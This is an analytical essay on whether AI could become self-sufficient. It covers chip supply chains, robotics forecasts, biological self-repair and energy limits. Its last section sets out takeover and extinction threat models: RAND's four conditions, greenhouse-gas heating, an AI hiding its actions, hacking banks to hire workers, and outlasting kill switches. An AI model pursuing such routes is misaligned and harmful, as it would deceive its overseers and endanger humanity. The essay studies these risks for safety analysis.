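|---|---|---|
| Pure silicon | Furnaces strip the oxygen from quartz, and chemical plants purify the silicon until about one atom in 100 billion is foreign | A handful of firms, mainly in Germany, the United States and Japan |
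| Wafers | A machine pulls a single large crystal out of molten silicon and saws it into discs | Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half |
| Processor | Machines coat each wafer, project a pattern onto it, etch it and repeat, in over 1,000 steps that take about three months | TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Memory | Similar factories make memory chips and stack them | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
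| Packaging | Machines join the processor and memory on a shared base | TSMC does most of the advanced work, and Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of one insulating film |
| Server | Assemblers add boards, power supplies and cooling | A few large firms, mostly Taiwanese |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They use extreme ultraviolet light, made by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Each machine has over 100,000 parts. The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss, and no other company makes equivalent ones.

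Making silicon wafers requires rare, very pure quartz for the crucibles that hold the molten silicon. The silicon itself starts out as fairly common quartz, although Cotra has described self-sufficient AI as using robots to mine very pure quartz and turn it into wafers. Much of the pure quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Both mining companies there stopped work when Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and stocks covered the gap, but a permanent closure would have been serious because crucibles wear out after one or a few crystals.

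A self-sufficient AI could do without extreme ultraviolet machines, which come from a single supplier and are the hardest in the chain to make, if it accepted slower chips. TSMC made the A100 without them, and an A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100. The AI would still need the older printing machines, which only three companies make in quantity, and almost everything else in the table.

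### Skill that nobody has written down

Even with the machines in place, chip-making depends on much practical experience. Intel has long followed a policy called Copy Exactly, under which it reproduces a successful factory down to details that seem irrelevant, because its engineers can't be sure which ones affect the chips. In 2019 TSMC had to scrap many wafers because of a faulty batch of a light-sensitive chemical, and it expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

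TSMC's first Arizona factory gives some idea of how long it takes to transfer this experience. In 2023 the company delayed the factory by about a year, saying that too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory later produced about the same share of working chips as TSMC's factories in Taiwan. This shows that the knowledge can be transferred, but in this case people who already had it were there to teach it.

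Chip factories are also among the most automated in the world. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers in sealed pods from one machine to the next, and software decides where each pod goes. People rarely touch the wafers, but they repair and adjust the machines, replace worn parts, and work out why a batch has failed. TSMC still employs over 80,000 people, many of them engineers.

Factories that make simpler products can run without people for longer. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc planned a factory where robots would build robots, with less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Since 2001 Fanuc has run a plant that can work unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time, but people still visit it, and it depends on chips and materials from elsewhere.

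### Repair robots and humanoids in 2026

As of late 2026, people still do most of the physical repairs in data centres. The robots there mainly handle standard objects. For decades, tape libraries have used robotic arms to move cartridges in and out of drives. The South Korean company Naver has robots that carry servers around one of its data centres and put them into storage. Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that handle the small plug-in modules connecting servers to optical cables.

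If between 1% and 30% of AI chips break permanently each year, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need to replace about 3 to 80 a day. A robot could probably do that if engineers designed the servers so that the chips slid out in trays, with no cables to untangle or coolant to drain. Such robots would remove the need for technicians, but the data centre would still depend on the whole supply chain for replacement trays.

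For general work, many companies are investing in humanoid robots, which can use tools and buildings designed for people. The industry shipped an estimated 13,000 to 18,000 of these robots in 2025, most of them from China. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and trials, so the number doing useful work every day was much smaller.

Companies rarely publish how often their humanoids break. One of the better accounts comes from Figure, an American manufacturer whose robots loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina for most of 2025. Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of work, about what a full-time employee does in eight months, and over 90,000 parts loaded. It said the forearm failed most often. The robots did a single repetitive task, and Figure's engineers were available to fix them.

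### When might AI become self-sufficient?

Cotra proposed in early 2026 that people forecast self-sufficient AI instead of arguing about whether AGI had arrived. She counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they already run the mines, factories and power stations, or could quickly take them over if everyone suddenly died, so knowing how to do the work isn't enough. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

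In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she breaks the path into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and says it may already have happened. The AI produced by automated research would then learn physical work much faster, so automating chip and power production would mainly require installing AI and building enough robots.

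AI might persist even if machines couldn't match current chip production. If removing all humans cut chip output by 95% and output then held steady, the number of working chips would eventually settle at about a twentieth of its former level.

In the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He based this on his reporting about robots. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, their maker had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, but it took years of further work to make them reliable enough.

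In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive on its own, such as self-repair, energy supply, mining, spare parts and self-replication. He asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it might take over a century, rather than rating them himself or surveying experts.

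In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. With full human support, the technologies would take up to several decades to develop. With no help, self-replication and ethical judgement might take over a century even on Earth, and in two runs so would many of the others. In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the pattern and rated the technologies easiest to develop in space with no people. Yamakawa suggests reasons this could be true, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations. A simpler explanation is that Gemini applied the scale backwards.

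These ratings are weak evidence, and Yamakawa warns against trusting them too much. They reflect common opinion from 2023 or earlier, and the list includes human ethics, even though bacteria survive without it. The figure of over a century is also not comparable with Cotra's forecast, because it assumes that AI systems develop the technologies alone, whereas she assumes that people and AI build the industry together and the people then die. The comparable estimate is the one that assumes full human support. It is several decades at most, which is closer to Lee's median than to Cotra's forecast.

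### Are robots' bodies good enough?

Cotra and Lee mostly agree that robots would need better hands but disagree about how much this matters. Human fingers have many touch sensors, which let people judge how hard to grip something fragile. Lee doubts that current robots come close, and thinks a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. Cotra sees robots' intelligence as the bigger problem and wants to know whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost rather than a lack of knowledge. Lee accepts that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

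Less durable robots use up more parts, so the industry needed to support them can be much larger than one would expect from the number of robots. Suppose a million robots each wear out one elbow motor a week, and each repair takes two hours of a robot's time. The repairs would keep only about 12,000 robots busy around the clock, but they would consume 52 million motors a year, each with its own copper, magnets and bearings.

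Cotra and Lee may disagree less about how fast robot production can grow. If companies make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year, they will have made a million in about seven years, ten million in ten and a hundred million in just over thirteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling could be enough. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which is a similar pace. The difference is that he thinks nobody has built a good prototype yet.

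### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs and companies to hire people for the rest. It is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it a box of parts than to buy a robot that can walk. The remaining tasks are also scattered. Thousands of mines, forests and cable networks would each need someone nearby, even if a person had to do only one job in a hundred.

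Automating 99% of the work is a great success for a business, but it could be as useless to a self-sufficient AI as the factory with 99% closure if the remaining tasks included an essential one, such as freeing a jammed conveyor.

Cotra answers that one general system could learn most of the leftover tasks together. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time, through training on a very broad range of text. She expects training on a broad range of physical tasks to work similarly. This could happen, but enormous amounts of text already existed, whereas companies have to use real robots to collect most data on physical work, or approximate it in simulations.

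Nobody knows how many people AI needs now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee doesn't dispute it. The number depends on how one counts, since a power-station worker who supplies a data centre also supplies hospitals and homes. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, find out which tasks people still do in it, and track the number of people from year to year, which would give better evidence than either side has now.

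Lee agrees that AI could run a society perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of people.

### Learning the unwritten skills

Lee's worry about chip engineers' unwritten knowledge is strongest if the engineers vanish before anyone has automated their work. Cotra thinks companies will have a good reason to automate it first. AI developers already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people slows the building of new factories, so training AI on their work would be profitable. Lee is less sure, because the routine work is mostly automated already and replacing the remaining staff might not make the machines run faster.

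The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the incentive to automate may be much weaker further up the supply chain. A company might pay a fortune to automate the adjustment of a chip-making machine, but probably not to automate a small supplier of valves or glue. An AI that learned quickly by trial and error could fill some of these gaps itself, but it would have to do so before existing stocks ran out. Cheap items that keep well, like screws, would therefore be less of a problem than chemicals that spoil within months.

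### Machines that grow

Self-sufficient AI might avoid relying on most of the chip industry by using technology closer to biology. Cotra suggests that very capable AI, with people and robots doing its laboratory work, could design microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI might eventually run on such machines instead of silicon chips. They would not require lithography or Spruce Pine quartz, and might not require humanoid robots.

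Lee agrees that a different kind of technology may be necessary, but sees this as a reason to expect delay. He compares robots with aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some ways, although nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. He thinks steel and plastic may similarly never match a hand that heals after a cut, and that developing an alternative could take decades even with very capable AI.

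Bacteria show that a microscopic system can make all its own parts from simple chemicals, so nothing in physics rules out Cotra's route. But no known organism does arithmetic anywhere near as fast as an AI chip, and nobody has designed a self-copying machine that could. Until someone does, this possibility is a reason to be less confident in long forecasts like Lee's, but it isn't enough to predict a particular date.

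## Is biological self-repair an advantage machines lack?

A bacterium makes all its own parts and has to keep making them. As *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* explains, its enzymes don't last forever, and growth would dilute them even if they did. If a cell stops replacing them, it dies. A chip needs no such upkeep while it works, but it can't replace its own parts when they fail.

### How organisms keep going

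Cells replace most of their damaged molecules, but they repair their DNA. Water, heat and the cell's own waste products damage the DNA in each human cell in tens of thousands of places every day. Each of DNA's two strands determines the sequence of the other, so enzymes can cut out a damaged piece and rebuild it from the opposite strand. If both strands break at the same place, the cell can sometimes use another copy of the chromosome as a guide.

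Cells also check for copying mistakes. The enzyme that copies human DNA inserts a wrong letter about once in every 100,000 letters. It corrects most of these mistakes itself, and other enzymes correct most of the rest, which leaves roughly one error per billion letters.

An adult body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, or around 1% of the total, mostly in the blood and the lining of the gut. If AI chips last six years on average, about 0.05% of them need replacing each day. But making new chips requires a worldwide industry, while bone marrow makes blood cells from digested food.

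Healing has limits. Skin closes over a cut, and a liver can regrow after a surgeon removes half of it, but a damaged heart mostly forms scar tissue. Most brain cells are as old as the person, and they last that long because they keep replacing their own molecules.

Reproduction avoids these limits by making a new body from materials that are easy to find. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on sugar, ammonia and a few salts, and in a rich broth it divides about every 20 minutes.

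### Does closure rule out machines?

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes their definition of an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the membrane that holds them together, whereas a server makes none of its own components.

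The definition doesn't require carbon. Maturana and Varela (1980) write in *On Machines, Living and Otherwise* that a machine's components matter only for the properties that let them interact as they do. A self-sufficient machine economy would regenerate the network that produced it, though it might not have a clear boundary. In *Metadesign*, Maturana describes living systems more narrowly as molecular machines. Robots and factories would not fit that description, but this wouldn't stop them from lasting.

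*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains a puzzle that the American biologist Robert Rosen worked on. If an organism has parts that do the work and other parts that repair them, what repairs the repairers? Adding another layer of repairers only raises the same question about that layer. Rosen answered that the parts must make each other in a loop. He called this closure to efficient causation, using Aristotle's term for whatever does the making, such as the carpenter who makes a table. The organism still needs food from outside, as the carpenter needs wood.

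Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen’s (M,R) system in process algebra*, describe the smallest version of the loop, in which A is food:

- f turns A into B.
- Φ turns B into more f.
- B turns f into more Φ.

According to Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, nobody disputes that organisms make their own catalysts. The controversy is over Rosen's further claims that an organism is therefore not a mechanism and that no computer can simulate it. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* repeats the claim that this self-production, called closure, makes organisms non-computable and so different from machines.

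There are good reasons to doubt Rosen's claim. *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) expresses the loop in lambda-calculus, a mathematical language that computers can run, and concludes that nothing in principle prevents a simulation. Critics replied that it left out an essential component. Gatherer and Galpin simulated the three-step loop directly. In some runs it settled into a steady state, but in one it stopped permanently partway through. They think this happens when two of the three ingredients run out by chance at the same time. They don't claim to have refuted Rosen, because his followers accept that computers can imitate such a system and deny only that computers can compute it in a stricter sense. *Closing the Loop* (2024) adds that other writers have often misunderstood his claim.

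How long machines could last doesn't depend on who is right. A factory is a physical object, so people might build one with closure even if no program could fully calculate its behaviour, just as evolution produced cells without any calculation.

*Genealogies of organizational closure* makes the bolder claim that this kind of self-making cannot occur in non-living natural systems. It also reports Rosen's objection that von Neumann confused a universal computer with a universal constructor in his work on a self-copying automaton. The objection is useful because an AI that can design a part can't necessarily make it. But a group of factories might make every machine it contained, including the machines that make the others. Rosen's followers might then refuse to call the group a machine, but that wouldn't change how long it lasted.

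*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) proposes treating closure as a postulate about how living systems are organised. On that view, closure describes organisms but isn't shown to be unique to them. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that consciousness depends on metabolism, though they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Even if they are right, an AI could last without being conscious.

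### Lasting by changing

Despite all this repair, individuals age. From about the age of 30, a person's yearly chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A typical mammal species lasts one or two million years, and more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Yet life as a whole has lasted over 3.5 billion years.

Life has lasted by changing. Each human child has about 70 new mutations. Most make no difference, and natural selection removes many of the harmful ones because their carriers die early or have fewer children. This is a kind of error correction, but it requires deaths, and it preserves only what helps organisms survive and reproduce. Over a billion years, mutations would scramble any stretch of DNA that did nothing useful.

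An experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 shows how a lineage can become something else. He started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells, and they have since passed 80,000 generations. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. *E. coli* normally can't do this, and biologists have long used that inability to tell it from other bacteria. It is therefore debatable whether the population was still *E. coli* or had become something else.

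The answer depends on what counts as persisting. If leaving descendants is enough, the bacteria persisted, and so did the fish from which people descend. If the organism must stay the same, hardly anything alive has persisted for a billion years. A digital mind could meet this stricter standard if its machines kept running, because frequently comparing several copies and correcting errors by majority vote could keep its file identical for that long.

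Some comparisons between life and machines are unfair because they hold machines to a stricter standard. People may count life as a success because some descendant always survives, but count AI as a failure if today's models disappear. By the standard applied to life, a machine civilisation would persist even if it had redesigned its minds and hardware many times.

For an AI with fixed goals, though, having successors that survive might not be enough, because it would still have failed if they wanted something else. But an AI that never changed would not learn anything new. Keeping the original in storage, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, would ease this conflict between preserving goals and learning. Lenski's team similarly freezes samples every 500 generations so that it can revive the ancestors and compare them with their descendants.

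### Mortal and immortal computation

A mind can be copied exactly only if its software doesn't depend on one particular device. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, calls computation immortal if the same model can run on different pieces of hardware. He calls it mortal if the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, as it is in brains.

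Suppose an analogue chip represents numbers by the strength of electric currents. One connection should multiply a signal by 0.5 but, because of a small manufacturing flaw, multiplies it by 0.47. During training, the network adjusts its other connections to compensate. On a second chip, the same connection multiplies by 0.54, so the first chip's settings give wrong answers there. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such a network is tied to its hardware and cannot survive that hardware's destruction.

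In return, mortal computation could save a lot of energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, report that moving data between a processor and separate memory can take nearly 100 times as much power as the calculations. A brain stores and processes information in the same place. Ororbia and Friston also expect mortal hardware to be cheaper to make, and Hinton notes that digital computers require precise fabrication.

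Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that portable computation is inherently wasteful. She gives the example of signaling with a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If a viewer can tell 16 angles apart, each carries four bits, but the viewer will make more mistakes, and the code will be hard to transfer to a different object. She argues that brains evolved under pressure to avoid this waste, so they exploit the specific properties of living cells. She therefore expects human-like AI to need a breakthrough in bioengineering or other hardware. But an AI company with its own power station can tolerate much more waste than an animal, which would starve.

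The main disadvantage of mortal computation is that knowledge is hard to transfer. Hinton describes how a younger analogue computer would have to learn slowly, by imitating an older one's outputs. A 400-gigabit network link could copy the four terabytes of a two-trillion-parameter model in 80 seconds. Sending the same file by speech, at about 39 bits a second, would take around 26,000 years. Teachers don't have to pass on every connection in their brains, but the gap is still enormous. Thousands of digital copies can also study different data and then combine what they have learned.

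Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of standard operations that a whole class of hardware can carry out, and mortal otherwise. He describes two ways to understand mortal computation. It might be ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't know, in which case a good enough scan of the device might allow a copy. Or it might use physical properties that no ordinary program can capture, in which case a scan might not be enough.

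Mortal computation ties software to particular hardware, but this doesn't make the hardware last. Brains work for decades because their cells maintain themselves. An analogue chip without self-repair would be as hard to copy as a brain and, like a GPU, unable to heal. Ororbia and Friston connect mortal computation with self-maintenance and think that human-level AI may need it. Hinton, by contrast, thinks digital systems will probably acquire knowledge far better than biological ones because they can share it.

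### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, claim that AI far beyond human ability is highly unlikely on present chips because it would need too much power. They estimate the power as:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. f is how many times more energy chips need than a brain for the same thinking, G is the number of people the AI must match, and s is how far it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

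They based f on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for about eight hours. Scaling this up to a human brain gave an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. An AI that surpassed one person would then need about 10¹⁵ watts, or 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. One that surpassed all eight billion people together would need trillions of times that capacity.

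A mistake in their calculation makes their f about four times too high. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the simulated tissue, so by their own figures simulating each second of thought would take 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, or 6.5 × 10¹² times the brain's 12 joules.

A much bigger problem is the choice of benchmark. Simulating how a brain's cells work may take far more computation than doing what the brain does, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI needn't copy the biology, but they assume equal intelligence still takes an equal amount of computation. They allow for a saving of only about a thousandfold.

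Measurements from 2025 make that hard to believe. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. A 20-watt brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds. With Stiefel and Coggan's value of f, a computer would need 90 gigawatt-hours to match one second of human thought. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The companies didn't publish the energy used, but all the world's data centres averaged about 47 gigawatts in 2024, about 20,000 times less than Stiefel and Coggan's figure for surpassing one person.

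They would reply that success in a limited field isn't general intelligence. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the earlier estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* and write that today's AI doesn't even attempt the dynamic thinking at which people excel. That gap may be real, but neither paper shows that closing it would take trillions of times more energy.

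Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values in their equation. The table does this but keeps their threefold margin. The first row uses Byrnes's guess that a future AI could match a person with one chip, at 1.3 kilowatts including cooling. The second row uses 50 chips, about enough to hold a two-trillion-parameter model.

| Hardware needed to match one person | Power to surpass one person | A million people | Eight billion people |
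|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 4 kilowatts | 4 gigawatts | 31 terawatts |
| Fifty chips | 195 kilowatts | 195 gigawatts | 1,560 terawatts |
| Stiefel and Coggan's estimate | 10¹⁵ watts | 10²¹ watts | 8 × 10²⁴ watts |

Nobody knows how many chips a human-level AI would need, but on either of the first two assumptions, one very capable AI could run on an ordinary data centre's power. Surpassing all eight billion people together would take at least 26 times America's generating capacity, which is about 1.2 terawatts. Energy could therefore limit how many such minds can run at once, but there is little reason to think it prevents superintelligence.

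### Would machines turn biological again?

*Where do minds belong?* (Scharf, 2016) discusses the idea that advanced aliens may be machines. Afflictor quotes Scharf's suggestion that intelligent beings might instead return to a "more efficient, organic existence".

Even if one chip could match a person, it would use about 65 times as much power as a 20-watt brain. But a brain needs a body, and together they use about 100 watts. The average American uses over 9 kilowatts when heating, transport and industry are included, so replacing people with machines wouldn't necessarily increase a civilisation's energy use.

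Chips can also become more efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit. An H100 uses over 200 million times that much energy per calculation. One calculation involves thousands of bits, so the possible saving is smaller but still large. The B200 does about 1.6 times as many calculations per joule as the H100. Most of Google's 33-fold saving came from changes to its models and software.

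A few years of data can't refute a suggestion about the distant future. If energy became scarce enough, an AI might well prefer hardware that worked like a brain, but it would have to give up easy copying. It could also save energy by running fewer copies or thinking more slowly. It could even switch itself off until power was available, which few animals can do.

### Hardware that heals

Engineers have already made some materials and circuits that repair themselves, and biologists have built small machines from living cells.

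| System | How it recovers | How long or how often | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic containing capsules of liquid (University of Illinois, 2001) | A crack breaks the capsules, and the liquid hardens | Usually once in each place | The liquid already inside |
| Layered composite (North Carolina State University, 2022) | Heat melts a plastic layer, which flows into the crack | About 100 times | Electricity and a working heater |
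| Amplifier chip (Caltech, 2013) | Sensors detect damage, and a processor adjusts the remaining circuits | Within a second of laser damage | Enough undamaged transistors |
| Flash memory with built-in heating (KAIST and NASA, 2016) | Heat removes trapped charge from the insulation | About 10,000 times | Intact wiring |
| Xenobots, tiny robots made of frog cells (2020) | The cells close wounds | About ten days without food | Cells from frog embryos |
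| Neural tissue on a chip (Johns Hopkins University) | The cells maintain themselves | Up to a month | Feeding, warmth and waste removal |

None of the non-living systems can make new parts. They use up a store of material, reverse one kind of damage, or keep working without the failed parts. Many AI chips already do something similar, replacing faulty rows of memory with spare rows until the spares run out. These methods could extend a chip's life, but they would not remove the need for new chips.

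Living hardware can make new parts, but so far it hasn't lasted as long as ordinary chips. Mok's *Chips With Neural Tissue Aim to Make AI More Energy Efficient* describes a Johns Hopkins system in which researchers reward neurons with dopamine for the right activity and have used them to steer a miniature car. The system has lasted a month at most, and that required continuous monitoring. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, says its commercial system can keep neurons alive for up to six months. The same kinds of cell can last over 80 years in a person, where blood, lungs, kidneys and an immune system sustain and protect them.

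Xenobots can also reproduce in a limited way. In 2021 researchers found that xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, which grew into new xenobots. The process lasted only a few generations, and people had to supply the cells, much as a self-copying factory might depend on imported chips.

### Carbon or design?

Organisms last because they can make all their own parts in a very small space. Carbon alone doesn't explain it, since living tissue stops working outside a suitable body. An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long, and its genome contains roughly nine million bits, about 30,000 times less than NASA's estimate for a lunar factory. Losing billions of these cells hardly matters, because any survivor with food can multiply again.

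Carbon does make this design easier. It forms long, varied molecules at ordinary temperatures, and many proteins fold into shape without a machine to position each atom, whereas chip-making needs furnaces, vacuum chambers and very precise light.

Machines could copy much of the design of biological self-repair without copying its chemistry. Engineers could use fewer kinds of parts, choose common materials, and build many small factories that can rebuild each other. Robots could make repairs at a larger scale, replacing whole trays of chips instead of molecules. Such a system would maintain itself even though none of its chips could heal. It might also use carbon-based materials where they worked better, and could grow some of them in tanks of bacteria.

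For now, biological self-repair is an advantage machines lack. A bacterium needs only itself and some food to make another bacterium, while making an AI chip still takes thousands of companies and their workers.

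## Does physical vulnerability limit AI's dominance over biological life?

AI's need for factories and electricity doesn't settle whether it could dominate biological life. People hold most of the power on Earth even though they would starve without crops and are much easier to kill than bacteria, which make all their own parts.

### Gaining power, keeping it and lasting forever

AI would have to overcome human resistance once to gain dominance, perhaps while it still relied on human-run power stations. It would then have to stay ahead of people through every later disaster and attack. Permanent dominance would be harder still, because the machine population would have to renew itself without end. Dominance can last for centuries and still end, as the Roman Empire's did in the Mediterranean. But even a short period of AI dominance would do permanent harm if the AI killed everyone before it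 broke down.

A hazard limits AI's dominance only if it hurts machines more than their rivals and the machines cannot recover before the rivals take over. Suppose a disaster leaves the machines with a fraction m of their power and people with a fraction r of theirs. The ratio of machine power to human power then becomes:

new ratio = old ratio × m/r

If machines start with ten times as much power as people, a disaster that halves machine power and leaves people unharmed still leaves the machines with five times as much. They lose their lead only if the fraction of machine power that survives is less than a tenth of the fraction of human power that survives, and they may regain it if they rebuild quickly.

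| Disaster | AI that depends on people | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flood or fire in one region | Little effect, because copies run elsewhere | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Worldwide blackout | Mostly stops within days | Keeps its lead if it has its own power and can repair the grid |
| Several years of darkness | Stops if too few workers survive | Probably increases its lead |

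A long worldwide blackout would also kill many people, because water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals need electricity. But the survivors could still think and act, and would decide which computers to restart. That gives them an advantage over an AI that depends on them, though not over one with its own reactors and repair robots.

Years of darkness would hurt people more directly than AI, by ruining harvests. An AI that depended on people to run a chip industry might still lose more. Humanity might recover from a few thousand survivors, while Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of workers. A famine that left a million people scattered around the world could therefore end AI without ending humanity.

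People can also exploit AI's physical vulnerability on purpose. Cutting the power to a data centre would shut down the machines and, unlike a flood, harm hardly anyone else. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions kill switches as one way to stop rogue AI agents. A switch works only if people know where the AI is running and can reach every copy before it moves elsewhere. But while AI depends on the public grid, its physical needs give people a more reliable means of control than any natural disaster would.

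### Would AI protect the people it needs?

Richards and colleagues think AI's dependence on people makes cooperation between them much more likely than conflict. They compare people's importance to AI with the importance of oxygen-producing plants to people. They write that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these on its own, because people supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build.

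They accept that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if machines ran the whole economy. But they expect reaching that point to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each major step.

If AI depends on human workers, it has a reason to keep some people alive, but perhaps not very many. Fifty million workers, for example, would be about 0.6% of the world's population. AI also wouldn't have to give those workers any freedom. People depend on cattle and keep more than a billion of them without giving them any say in how they live.

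The proposed checkpoints would help only if people were able and willing to stop at them. A RAND paper on the convergence of advanced robotics and AI finds no straightforward way to regulate dangerous combinations of the two without hindering innovation. It recommends acting before companies fully deploy the technology. Each step towards automation would probably be profitable, so a government that stopped would give up that profit while others carried on.

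### What would AI need to cause human extinction?

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humans. The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

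Even detonating all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. An AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the Earth with a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere for people to live.

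Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Surviving without human maintainers is therefore one of the conditions, and it matters most in the disease scenario, because the AI would have to keep working after society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's view that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

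The condition seems less necessary for heating the planet. According to The Sociable, that scenario would require at least the aim of causing extinction and the ability to organise chemical manufacturing on a huge scale and hide it. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could go on heating the Earth long after the AI had stopped. This scenario looks like an exception to Vermeer's claim that an AI without all four abilities would fail. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could cause extinction with only the first three, if it kept its human workforce until it had released enough gas.

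### Controlling people without replacing them

Dominating people would take much less than killing them all. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025), a reply to the RAND team, points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. But a German army had already been fighting its way across the country for four days, and an AI would need some comparable way to enforce its orders. The Observatory is right, though, that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to make itself independent of people.

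Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, a list that does not include operating without human workers.

An AI could get human help by persuading people with false stories, threatening them, or paying them with money it had earned or stolen. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Paying 30 million workers $50,000 a year each would cost $1.5 trillion, a little over 1% of the world's yearly economic output. Most of them would be doing jobs that companies already pay for, so an AI that secretly controlled those companies might not need much extra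 money.

Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons. They propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. This could help against lies, but it is harder to guard against an AI that gets work done by paying ordinary wages. A technician hired to repair a transformer at the usual rate may have no reason to suspect anything, and refusing the repair could also harm a nearby hospital that depends on the transformer.

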